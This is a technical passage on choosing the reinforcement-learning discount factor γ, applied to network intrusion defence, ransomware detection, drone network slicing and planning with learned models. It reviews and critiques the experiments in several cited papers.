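The discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is infinite only if damage grows forever, which cannot happen in a real network because it has a finite number of machines to infect. Suppose instead that the loss grows by 3% per step from 1 until it reaches a ceiling of 100, which takes 156 steps, and then stays there. The discounted total is then finite for any γ below 1, at about 46 for γ = 0.95 and about 3,100 for γ = 0.99.

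The ceiling removes the mathematical objection to γ = 0.99, but the two discount factors now lead to very different choices. A defence that carries a penalty of 500 and stops the intrusion at the start is well worth using at γ = 0.99, but far from worthwhile at γ = 0.95. Both values led to the same choice in the containment example because all the damage came within six steps. When the intrusion grows slowly, most of the damage comes after the 20-step horizon that γ = 0.95 implies.

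The growth condition is still useful because it shows when the designer needs a realistic estimate of where the growth stops. If γg is above 1, the value of a defence depends mainly on that ceiling. The designer could avoid estimating it by lowering γ until the sum converges, but the resulting value would depend more on the chosen γ than on the network. A γ of 0.95 is right here if the intrusion really has a 4% chance of ending by itself at each step.

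### Endings that the defender can influence

Multiplying γ by 1−h is correct only if the ending is neutral and the agent can't affect its probability. Retiring old equipment on a fixed schedule may qualify, but defeat by the intruder doesn't, because the defender's job is to prevent it.

Suppose a network earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and an intruder destroys it with probability 4% per step. At γ = 0.99, the network is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.96), or about 20. Better access controls would lower the probability to 1% and raise the value to about 50, so they are worth about 30. A designer could instead remove the intruder from the model and multiply γ by 0.96, which also gives a value of about 20. But γ would then stay at about 0.95 even if the agent added the access controls, so the agent would not give up any reward to add them.

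The calculation also leaves out the damage caused by defeat. If losing the network causes damage of 100, the expected discounted damage is about 80 at a hazard rate of 4% and about 50 at 1%. The access controls are then worth 60 in total, twice as much as before. Folding the hazard rate into γ omits this damage because it sets all rewards after defeat to zero.

In network defence, that can make defeat look attractive. The rewards are mostly penalties, for infected machines or interrupted services, and these stop once the network is destroyed. If the intruder in the containment example has a 4% chance per step of destroying everything, folding that chance into γ lowers the discounted damage from 60 to 49, so the risk of a total loss makes containment look less valuable.

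Huang and Zhu include the end of the intrusion in their model of a network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that let a defender watch an intruder without exposing real systems. The model has one state for each of eleven honeypots, one for the real network and a final state that the process can't leave. The process enters the final state when the defender ejects the intruder or the intruder gives up. At each honeypot, the defender can eject the intruder, record its activity or interact with it at a low or high level. High interaction takes a lot of resources, but it makes the intruder likely to stay longer and less likely to move on to the real network.

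The chance of an ending therefore depends on the defender's action, and the agent can learn which action is worth taking. Huang and Zhu still discount rewards, but they do so because information about an attack becomes less useful as it ages. Fedus and colleagues likewise note that hazard may depend on the policy as well as the environment, since an agent that enters dangerous states faces more risk, but they assume in their own method that the policy doesn't affect hazard.

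### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Even when the ending is neutral, a defender rarely knows its probability. For distant rewards, this uncertainty mathematically supports a higher γ, although a lower one may seem more cautious.

We can write the chance of surviving one step as e^(−λ), where λ is the continuous-time hazard rate. A 4% chance of not surviving a step corresponds to λ ≈ 0.041. If λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting γ^t with γ = e^(−λ).

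Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ and gives each possible value the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential distribution with mean k, so low hazard rates are the most likely and high ones are possible. To find the chance of surviving t steps, we average e^(−λt) over all values of λ:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The result is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls as 1/(1 + kt). Fedus and colleagues take this derivation from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, who offered it as a possible explanation of why people and animals discount in roughly this way. A different belief about λ gives a different curve. For example, if every value between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

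The table compares a known hazard rate of 0.05 with an uncertain one that has the same mean.

| Steps of delay | Weight if λ is known to be 0.05 | Weight if λ is uncertain with mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.00000000001 | 0.04 |

The weights are almost equal at first, but uncertainty about the hazard rate makes a reward 100 steps away count about 25 times as much. This is because a situation that has lasted 100 steps probably has a low hazard rate, so the estimate falls from 5% to k/(1 + 100k), or about 0.8%. An agent that treated the average hazard rate as certain would neglect the cases in which the situation lasts a long time, which is when a compounding threat does most of its damage.

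Hyperbolic discounting also makes the growth problem worse. If losses grow by 3% per step without a ceiling, their total is infinite under 1/(1 + kt) for any k, because the losses eventually grow faster than the weights shrink. In this example, λ has a 45% chance of being below ln 1.03, or about 0.03, and whenever it is, the losses grow faster than the chance of survival falls. A ceiling on the damage isn't always enough, since even a constant loss has an infinite total under this rule. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

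Discounting of this kind can lead an agent to abandon its plans, as Hutter noted. A defender can avoid this by lowering its estimate of the hazard rate as it survives. If it discounts from the updated estimate after 100 steps, for example, the relative weights of two future dates stay the same. The inconsistency appears only if the agent returns to its original estimate at every step, ignoring how long the situation has already lasted.

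Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world with several paths. Path n is n² steps long and gives a reward of n, so path 3 takes 9 steps and gives a reward of 3. The simulation draws a new hazard rate for each episode, with a mean of 0.05, and the agent doesn't see it. The expected value of a path is its reward multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), where k is the mean hazard rate and t is the number of steps. Paths 4 and 5 are equally good, at 2.22. An agent that assumed the hazard rate was always 0.05 would use γ = 0.951 and choose path 3, which has an expected value of only 2.07.

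The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002, while the best agent with a single γ had an error of 0.566. However, a single γ of 0.975 was enough to choose the right path. Hyperbolic discounting would help more if the agent had to make many choices with different delays. When the true hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's advantage nearly vanished, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266. On Atari games, where there is little hazard of this kind, Fedus and colleagues found no significant difference between acting on hyperbolic and ordinary values.

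A defender may also be able to estimate the hazard rate from records of past intrusions. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) proposes using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, and then choosing a single γ to match. The paper is a research plan and doesn't test this step. The estimate would also need to separate intruders who left on their own from those a defender removed, for the reasons given above.

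### Evidence from trained defenders

One experiment seems to support a lower γ. Zhou, Enoch and Kim (2022), in *Markov Decision Process For Automatic Cyber Defense*, recommend a γ between 0.8 and 0.9 for network defence. They modelled eight machines and an attacker who could reach two of them from outside. The defending program could block connections or patch weaknesses, but it was penalised for doing so. It was also penalised for every machine the attacker captured, based on the severity of that machine's weakness. It used Q-learning with a table of estimated values for every action in each of 1,492 states.

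Zhou and colleagues' results don't support the upper limit of their range. They report that the reward of the best defence rose almost linearly as γ increased, and they give no result showing that it falls above 0.9. They chose the range because immediate rewards "still need to be considered in some cases".

Zhou and colleagues also don't describe a common scale for comparing the learned defences. The values in their table are discounted by the γ used in training. When the attacker could take any route, the best defence was to block the two outside connections, one after the other, at costs of 2.1 and 4.3. The table gives this defence a value of −5.97, which is −2.1 − 0.9 × 4.3. The same two actions would score −4.25 at γ = 0.5 and −6.4 at γ = 1. These scores fall as γ rises, so the change of scale doesn't explain the improvement the paper reports, but it does make scores from different values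 of γ a poor guide to which defence is better.

The task was also easy for a short-sighted agent, because two actions ended the threat and a horizon of five or ten steps was ample. Zhou and colleagues treated an attack as another action the program could choose, alongside the defences. The learned values are therefore based on the assumption that the intruder attacks only when no defence would be better, which understates how a real intrusion spreads.

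In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) score agents on a common scale, which this experiment lacked. They count the machines the intruder controls at each step, including those the defender recovers before the step ends, so the score doesn't depend on γ or on the reward used in training. They applied it to agents trained with different rewards, all with the default γ of 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps. Varying γ and comparing the agents on this score would test the recommended range much better.

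Their analysis of a popular simulator, CAGE 2, also shows why a γ of 0.9 could be too low. The standard reward subtracts 0.1 for each step an office computer is infected and 1 for restoring it. By the condition from the drainage example, a permanent repair saves more reward than it loses only if γ exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent with γ = 0.9 would need another reason to make the repair, such as stopping the intruder from spreading. If the intruder retakes the machine in fewer than ten steps, the repair is a net loss at any γ.

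Bates and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward mostly let the intruder keep the office computers and fought it deeper in the network. Per episode, they restored office computers 16 times and the more important enterprise machines 57 times. Other agents received a reward of 1 for each step in which the intruder controlled no machine beyond its starting point, and 0 otherwise. These agents restored office computers 63 times and enterprise machines only 3 times, and the intruder gained high-level access to enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode instead of 22. Changing the reward made the agents defend earlier without any change to γ. However, the intruder disrupted the most critical server slightly more often with the second reward, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03.

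In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) trained five agents to defend a network together in a larger simulator, CAGE 4, over episodes of 500 steps. Each agent had separate policies for investigating machines and for recovering them, and a master policy chose between the two. Singh and colleagues chose γ = 0.99 by tuning, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, or a fifth of an episode.

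The most successful master policy was a rule written by hand that recovered a machine when there were clear signs of an intrusion and otherwise investigated. It earned an average reward of −130, compared with −182 for a learned master policy. Singh and colleagues attribute its success to recovering machines promptly, before the attack could grow. The policies that carried out those recoveries had learned with γ = 0.99, so a defender can act promptly without a low γ, though the rule that decided when to recover wasn't learned.

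A version that learned all its policies at once had the shortest average recovery time, 36 steps instead of 45, but it earned only −256, and almost two thirds of its recoveries were on machines that had no intruder. Even under the best policy, a typical infection lasted about 45 steps. A penalty 45 steps away keeps 64% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and less than 1% at γ = 0.9, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would learn little about how an infection ends.

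### Adaptive and patient attackers

The argument from adaptation is partly right, because it is hard to predict which machine an intruder will attack in 100 steps, or how. But a defender can often predict that an intruder left alone will control more machines by then, which is what matters for containment. A lower γ reduces the weight of every reward at a given delay, whether or not it is predictable.

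Training against more varied attackers deals with the problem more directly. Singh and colleagues tested their defenders against four kinds of attacker and found that the investigation policy had to change with the attacker's behaviour, while the recovery policy worked against all four with little change. They then briefly trained both policies further against a stealthy attacker. A master policy using them earned −163, compared with −185 when everything was trained from scratch. However, their attackers followed fixed probabilities and didn't respond to the defence.

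In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. They warn that a defender trained against one fixed attacker is likely to fail against others, and recommend training against attackers that switch strategies or learn alongside the defender. They don't suggest lowering γ to fix the problem.

Most simulators reset the network after a fixed number of steps. Hicks and colleagues say this horizon is too short and biases agents towards short-term wins. Real networks don't reset, and some intruders stay hidden for months or years before they attack. For such threats, Hicks and colleagues recommend considering tasks without a fixed end. An adaptive attacker can also easily exploit a short horizon by staying quiet until the consequences fall beyond it.

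Hicks and colleagues add that the length of a step matters here too. Scanning a machine may take seconds and restoring it much longer, but standard discounting treats both as one step. Huang and Zhu avoid this in their honeypot model by discounting by elapsed time, so a stay of length τ multiplies later rewards by e^(−ρτ), where ρ is a fixed rate.

If a step lasts one minute, a defender with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 minutes, and a 500-step episode covers a little over eight hours. An intruder who waits six months before acting waits about 263,000 steps. A horizon that long would require γ = 0.999996, which would make learning difficult. It would be more practical to have one agent respond minute by minute and another search for hidden intruders, making one decision a day. The second agent would need a γ of only about 0.995 for a six-month horizon.

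## Detecting ransomware one file at a time

Labeling files one at a time is a simpler problem than defending a network if the label given to one file doesn't affect the files that follow. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained agents to recognize ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Some of the agents missed nearly twice as much ransomware at a high γ as at a low one, and the paper calls γ a "security-critical deployment hyperparameter". This result is weaker evidence for using a lower γ in security than it appears, because it has a narrower explanation.

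### The experiment

Ferdous and colleagues collected 2,000 Windows programs, half of them ransomware from 30 families and half harmless. They ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it could do no damage, and summarized its behaviour in 103 numbers, such as how many files it renamed. The agent receives these numbers for one program, classifies it as ransomware or harmless, gets a reward and moves on to the next. Each episode is one pass through 1,600 training programs in a new random order.

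They compared four algorithms. DQN is the deep Q-learning algorithm used in the road study, and DDQN is a variant that overestimates values less. PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly, using learned values to judge whether an answer turned out better than expected.

Ferdous and colleagues also used two reward functions, both of which gave 1 for a correct answer. The symmetric reward gave −1 for any mistake, while the asymmetric reward gave −2 for missing ransomware and −0.5 for a false alarm. The researchers combined each algorithm and reward with γ = 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. They trained 15 agents per combination, using three random seeds and five ways of splitting the programs into training and test sets. That made 480 runs of 10,000 steps each.

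Under the symmetric reward, A2C's rate of missed ransomware rose from 0.026 at γ = 0.10 to 0.049 at γ = 0.99. Under the asymmetric reward, it rose from 0.031 to 0.041. PPO had the highest rate of the four algorithms, 0.055, at γ = 0.99 with the symmetric reward. DDQN and DQN were less sensitive to γ. With the asymmetric reward, DDQN's rate rose from 0.008 to 0.015, and DQN's stayed between 0.008 and 0.011.

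### Why every γ has the same best answer

For a single answer, the Bellman equation is

value of an answer = expected reward for that answer + γ × expected value of the next program

The simulator shuffles the programs before the episode starts, so the next program is the same whatever the agent answers. The second term is therefore equal for both answers, and it cancels when we subtract one value from the other:

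value of "ransomware" − value of "harmless" = expected reward for "ransomware" − expected reward for "harmless"

The difference doesn't depend on γ. The optimal policy is the same for every γ, so an agent with exact values would give the same answers at γ = 0, 0.10 and 0.99.

The reward function, by contrast, affects the best answer. Suppose a program's behaviour suggests a 40% chance that it is ransomware. Under the symmetric reward, "harmless" has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "ransomware" has −0.2, so the agent should let the program through. Under the asymmetric reward, "harmless" has 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and "ransomware" has 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the agent should raise the alarm. The asymmetric reward lowers the threshold for raising the alarm from a 50% chance of ransomware to 33%, and γ doesn't affect either threshold.

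Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of treating a series of patients, where treating one doesn't affect the condition of the next. The stricter definition in *Reinforcement Learning* also requires each state to be independent of the one before. The cancellation requires only that actions don't affect later states, so it would also apply to a program that forecasts the weather, even though today's weather affects tomorrow's.

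### How a high γ adds noise

In practice, an agent has to estimate the values, and a high γ makes the values of the two answers harder to tell apart. The table shows these values under the symmetric reward, assuming that many programs remain and the agent answers correctly on all of them.

| γ | Value of a correct answer | Value of a wrong answer | Noise from the next four programs, relative to the answer's own |
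|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | −0.89 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98 | 3.8 |

The gap is always 2, but at γ = 0.99 an error of about 2% in one of the estimates is enough to hide it.

The last column applies to A2C, which updates its policy after every five programs. In its usual form, A2C credits each answer with its own reward plus the discounted rewards from the rest of the batch. The first answer's credit therefore includes rewards for four later answers that it didn't influence. If mistakes are independent, the variance from those later rewards is 1% of the variance of the first answer's own reward at γ = 0.10, and almost four times the variance of that reward at γ = 0.99. Ferdous and colleagues also suspect that the short batches made A2C unstable at high γ.

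They attribute DDQN's stability partly to experience replay, in which an agent learns repeatedly from stored steps. The short runs may also have helped, because DDQN updates the estimates it uses for the future term only every 500 steps, or 20 times in a run. At γ = 0.99, its values could therefore grow to only about 18 instead of 100, which limits the noise they add.

If noise is the cause, longer training should narrow the gap between high and low γ, because the agents are all approaching the same policy. A run of 10,000 steps is only about six passes through the training programs, and it gave PPO about five batches of 2,048 steps to learn from. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained PPO agents to defend a small simulated network. With default settings, performance levelled off by about 2.5 million steps, but with a different discount factor it was still rising. Comparing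 values of γ after a fixed number of steps can therefore make slow learning look like a worse final policy.

### How far the numbers carry

Ferdous and colleagues tested the differences between rewards and between algorithms for statistical significance, but not the effect of γ. Their tables suggest that low values worked better. They list the best γ for each combination of algorithm, reward and seed, and 20 of the 24 results are 0.10 or 0.50. If γ made no difference, the chance of getting so many low values would be less than one in a thousand. But the results aren't independent, since they come from the same 2,000 programs, and one seed's row for DDQN is identical to another's. With the asymmetric reward, however, PPO did best at γ = 0.90 with two of the three seeds, and DQN did best at γ = 0.99 with one.

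The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ferdous and colleagues describe A2C's rates as averages over three seeds, but the 0.031 at γ = 0.10 matches a single seed, and the three seeds in their tables (0.031, 0.026 and 0.028) average 0.028. For the symmetric reward, they report an average of 0.047 across all four values of γ. If the rates at γ = 0.10 and γ = 0.99 were 0.026 and 0.049, the other two would have to average 0.057. That is higher than PPO's 0.055, the worst rate they report for any of the four algorithms.

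The choice of algorithm mattered more than γ. With the asymmetric reward, DDQN at its worst γ missed about half as much ransomware as A2C did at γ = 0.10. Varying γ across the whole range changed DQN's result by only about three programs in a thousand.

Ferdous and colleagues chose their best configuration using the same test programs on which they report its performance, which tends to make the reported performance too high. The configuration was DDQN with the asymmetric reward and γ = 0.10. With the best seed, it missed 8 of the 1,000 ransomware programs and raised 9 false alarms. With the second seed, it missed 10 and raised 10 false alarms, and with the third, it missed 8 and raised 17. Its low rate of missed ransomware therefore holds across all three seeds, but its low rate of false alarms depends partly on a lucky seed.

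They also cite earlier evidence for a low γ, from *Deep Q-Learning based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021). In that experiment, an agent sorted records of network traffic into normal activity and types of attack, and its choices again didn't affect the next record. Its accuracy was highest at γ = 0.001 (78.1%), but it was lower at γ = 0.1 (74.7%) than at γ = 0.9 (75.8%). One of the other scores reported for γ = 0.001 must be wrong, because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 and can't exceed their average of 0.77.

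### Whether detection needs reinforcement learning

If the answer for one file doesn't affect later files, a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples, can do the same job without γ. Ferdous and colleagues tested three such classifiers. A small neural network and logistic regression, a linear method, each missed about 25 ransomware programs in a thousand, compared with about 9 for DDQN averaged over its seeds. The third, a convolutional network, missed 76. But logistic regression classified 98.5% of all programs correctly, slightly more than PPO or A2C in the comparison at γ = 0.10, and it trained in 0.04 seconds instead of 14 to 16.

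DDQN's advantage can't come from planning ahead, because there is nothing to plan for. It may come from details of training or from the threshold each method used for raising an alarm. Both of the better classifiers had at least twice as many misses as false alarms, even though training weighted misses five times as heavily. A lower threshold would have caught more ransomware but also raised more false alarms. Ferdous and colleagues compare performance across thresholds only for the reinforcement learning agents, so it is unclear how much of DDQN's lead would remain if the classifiers' thresholds were adjusted.

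In their review of 66 security papers, McFadden and colleagues warn that linking independent samples into a sequence introduces false dependencies between them, and recommend contextual bandit methods for such tasks. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already treated each app as a separate one-step episode when detecting malicious Android apps, so there were no later rewards for γ to discount.

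They trained on one year of apps and tested on later years, using two datasets and two ways of describing the apps. Without retraining, their agent beat the best supervised classifier in three of the four combinations, by 5 to 10 points on an F1 score averaged over time, and lost by 4 points in the other. Linking the apps into a sequence raised the agent's score by 0.4 to 2.9 points in three of the four. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the designs with and without the sequence scaled their rewards differently. Removing the sequence makes choosing γ unnecessary, but there is no clear evidence that it improves detection.

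### When a label changes what comes next

In the ransomware simulation, a program that the agent misses never runs on a real computer, so the asymmetric penalty of 2 has to represent all the damage the program would have done. This works if the designer can estimate the damage in advance and nothing the agent does later can reduce it. On a working computer, the missed program would start encrypting files and might spread to other machines, so the next state would depend on the agent's answer and γ would no longer cancel. The experiment supports a low γ, or γ = 0, for decisions that don't affect future states. It gives little evidence about a spreading intrusion, where a low γ can give too little weight to the later damage that makes containment worthwhile.

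Decisions about one file can affect later ones if people check some of the files. McFadden and colleagues' Android detector could also refer an app to a human analyst, and in some tests it later retrained on the analysts' labels. They cite an estimate that an average company can review only 80 apps a day, so a referral uses analyst time that a later app might need more. But the analyst's label may also improve later decisions. An agent with one-step episodes can't account for either effect unless the designer includes it in the immediate reward.

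### A low γ where actions do matter

*Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning for UAV-based 5G network slicing* (Bista, Bradai and colleagues, 2025) used an even lower γ in a problem where actions clearly affect later states. It simulated four drones acting as mobile base stations for phone users. Network slicing divides the network's capacity among classes of user, and the drones had to give premium users the best service while saving battery power. A drone starts each move where the last one ended, and moving drains its battery.

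They used γ = 0.01 for MADQN, a version of deep Q-learning for several agents, because values between 0.9 and 0.99 had made its estimates unstable and its performance worse. The reason is similar to the one in the ransomware experiment, but here a low γ also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose a drone needs three moves to reach 20 premium users, and nothing else improves on the way. The study's reward formula adds a bonus of 100 for each step the drone covers them and subtracts 0.5 for the energy used in each full-speed move. At γ = 0.01, the drone stays where it is, because a bonus two steps away is worth only 0.01, compared with 98 at γ = 0.99.

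The agents with γ = 0.01 still collected the most total reward in the rural setting, about 4.5 million compared with 4.0 million for MAPPO. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO and used γ = 0.99. In the city, the agents with γ = 0.01 collected 1.5 million, compared with 3.0 million for MAPPO. MADDPG, which used γ = 1, collected about 1 million in both settings. The algorithms differ in much more than γ, and Bista and colleagues leave a full comparison of discount factors to future work.

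The simulator also reduced the need for foresight by automatically sending a drone to recharge when its battery fell to 10%. Recharging to the full level of 90% at 2% per step takes 40 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.01 would give almost no weight to the service the drone could provide afterwards.

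## Planning with a model learned from little data

The drones' low γ kept a learning algorithm stable, and a better algorithm might have made it unnecessary. But a low γ can also help an agent that computes everything exactly, if it has only a few observations of how the world works. Such an agent may earn more reward over the long run by planning with a shorter horizon.

### A trial of two road surfaces

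Suppose a road agency can choose between a standard surface and one that costs 1 unit more. Either surface may turn out sound or faulty, and a sound one saves 1 unit every year, forever, starting next year. The agency has tried each surface on ten roads, and it plans as if the proportion that turned out sound in the trial were the true probability. Researchers call this certainty equivalence.

Like the permanent drainage, a sound surface is worth 99 at γ = 0.99, but only 4 at γ = 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the agency buys the more expensive surface if it was sound on even one more road than the standard surface, because a tenth of 99 is far more than the extra cost. With γ = 0.8, the agency buys it only if it leads by at least three roads. If both surfaces are sound half the time, the more expensive one leads by chance by at least one road in 41% of trials and by at least three in 13%.

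The agency with γ = 0.99 is therefore about three times as likely as the one with γ = 0.8 to pay extra for no benefit. It multiplies the errors in its estimates by a much larger future value, although the estimates themselves are no worse.

### The planning loss

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this effect for decision processes in general in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent knows the rewards and observes n samples of the next state for each action in each state. It builds a model from the observed frequencies and finds the policy that is optimal in that model under a training discount factor γ. The planning loss is the difference in value between the best possible policy and this one, at the starting state where the difference is largest. Both policies are valued in the real process using the evaluation discount factor γₑ.

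Jiang and colleagues prove that, for any γ up to γₑ, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

planning loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + 2R/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ. The bound is easier to read in terms of the effective horizons H = 1/(1−γ) and Hₑ = 1/(1−γₑ):

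planning loss ≤ R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

The first term covers the consequences the agent ignores. It is zero when γ = γₑ and grows as γ falls. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it equals 90 times the largest reward.

The second term covers estimation error, and it shrinks as γ falls for two reasons. One is the factor H², since errors matter less over a short horizon. The other is N, the number of policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward in every state. If no state has a tie for that reward, only one policy can be optimal, and errors in the estimated transition probabilities can't change it.

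Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. A policy that is optimal at some γ is also optimal at a higher γ in a slower version of the same process, in which each step has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. At a high enough γ, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies there are to choose between, the more likely it is that a poor one looks best in the data by luck. In statistics, the same problem is called overfitting, when a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data.

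More data shrinks only the second term, so the best γ rises with n. If we treat N as fixed and write c for the square root, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(4c). Since c is proportional to 1/√n, the best horizon grows in proportion to √n until it reaches Hₑ. Doubling the horizon therefore takes four times as much data. The table gives results for ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γₑ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,024.

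| Samples per action in each state | Best horizon | Best γ | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 steps | 0.67 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 steps | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30 steps | 0.97 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 steps | 0.99 | 52 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so with 1,000 samples the guarantee is almost uninformative. The bound explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but it is far too loose for choosing γ.

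### Random processes with ten states

Jiang and colleagues also measured the loss directly in 1,000 random processes with ten states and two actions, using γₑ = 0.99. The agent learned from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random steps, or about 2.5 to 25 observations per action in each state. In a typical process, the γ with the lowest loss was well below 0.99 and rose as the data increased.

The average best γ stayed below about 0.65 even with the most data, partly because the researchers broke ties at random. In such small problems, neighbouring values of γ often lead to the same policy. Even with a perfect model, every γ between the Blackwell discount factor and 0.99 would tie, so the average would still be below 0.99. The loss curves are therefore better evidence than the average best γ.

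Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead also earned the most reward when the model was accurate but too large to solve exactly. The agent simulated 5,000 to 100,000 possible futures before each decision, and the best number of steps increased with the number of simulations.

These random processes suit a low γ. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effects mostly disappear within a few steps. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) examined what limits the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. One of their bounds, which Lefebvre and Durand (2025) restate in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, depends on how much the values of different states vary. If the values of any two states differ by no more than the largest single reward, the loss from lowering γ from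 0.99 to 0.9 is at most 9 times that reward, compared with 90 times without this condition. A road network doesn't meet the condition, because a network in good repair is worth many years of savings more than a ruined one.

### A lower γ as a penalty

Many agents learn values directly from experience without building a model. Their standard learning rule changes the estimated value V of a state by α(r + γV′ − V), where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and V′ is the estimated value of the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ produces the same changes as keeping γₑ while multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ, dividing the learning rate by the same factor and adding a penalty of λV², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ).

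For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.1 and λ is 0.05. The penalty subtracts 2λV, or 0.1V, inside the brackets:

(α/1.1)(1.1r + 0.99V′ − V − 0.1V) = α(r + 0.9V′ − V)

A penalty like this is a form of regularisation, which pulls estimates towards a simple default to limit the effect of noise. The default here is a value of zero for every state.

Amit and colleagues tested when a lower discount factor, γ, helps by having agents estimate values in random four-by-four grids. It reduced the error most when there was little data, when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between states. A short record of a slow process is less representative of the whole. A standard L2 penalty, based on the squares of the learned parameters, helped about as much.

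When the agents also had to choose actions, their average loss was 58 at γ = 0.99 with no L2 penalty. Lowering γ alone reduced it to 52, adding the penalty alone to 50, and doing both to 47. The best γ again depended on the amount of experience. It was 0.8 for a simulated four-legged robot with 100,000 training steps, but around 0.99 across the simulated robots with 200,000.

### Regularising the wrong estimates

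A lower γ regularises some estimates more than others. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that planning with a lower γ gives the same policy as keeping γₑ and changing the model so that, with probability ε, the next state comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state and action. This change adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it cancels when actions are compared, as the value of the next program did in the ransomware experiment. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 9%.

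Lowering γ therefore amounts to assuming that actions affect the next state less than the data suggest. We can express the strength of this assumption as a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. When ε is 1/11, there is one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action the agent has seen 1,000 times gets 100 and an action it has seen ten times gets one. A designer would want to add more for the second action than for the first, because the estimate based on ten observations is the one that needs correcting.

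Amit and colleagues point out a similar problem with their penalty, which is weaker for states the agent rarely visits and doesn't affect states it never visits. That fits their finding that a lower γ helps less when the data are uneven.

Rathnam and colleagues instead set the amount of regularisation separately for each action in each state. In their experiments, even adding the same number of imaginary observations everywhere did better than lowering γ. With ten imaginary observations, the prior assumption has a weight of 50% after ten real observations and about 1% after 1,000. Their earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023), also tested the separate settings in a simulator of cancer treatment.

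### What the agent can't see

Agents often see only part of the state. A road inspector may see cracks without knowing whether the foundation has failed. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random processes with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With only one observation, γ = 0 was enough to produce the optimal policy.

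Merging states makes actions appear to have less effect, because two actions that lead to different states may produce the same observation. The agent then gains less by looking ahead, and raising γ above the Blackwell discount factor only increases the estimation error.

However, this result depends on the assumption that each observation always represents the same even mix of underlying states, whatever the agent did before. Under that assumption, an agency that never inspects its roads can't improve them by repairing them, since their average condition never changes. In reality, regular repairs keep roads in better condition even if nobody inspects them, and a far-sighted agency would pay for those repairs. An agent that remembers its past actions can take this into account, so it is worth giving an agent memory before shortening its horizon.

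Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and added noise to the sensor readings. Without noise, the highest γ they tried, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise, the agents couldn't learn the task at any γ.

### Events outside the agent's control

Some uncertainty comes from events that the agent observes but can't influence. A hospital allocating beds in a pandemic can't control how many patients arrive, and a road agency can't control the weather. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand study agents that know how their actions work but have an imperfect forecast of such events. The agents learn offline, from a fixed set of records.

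Their bound has the same first term as Jiang and colleagues'. The second term is the product of γ/(1−γ), the largest forecast error and the largest difference the inputs can make to a state's value. A poor forecast therefore does no harm if γ = 0 or if the inputs don't matter. In small random processes, the best γ fell as the forecast got worse and as the inputs mattered more.

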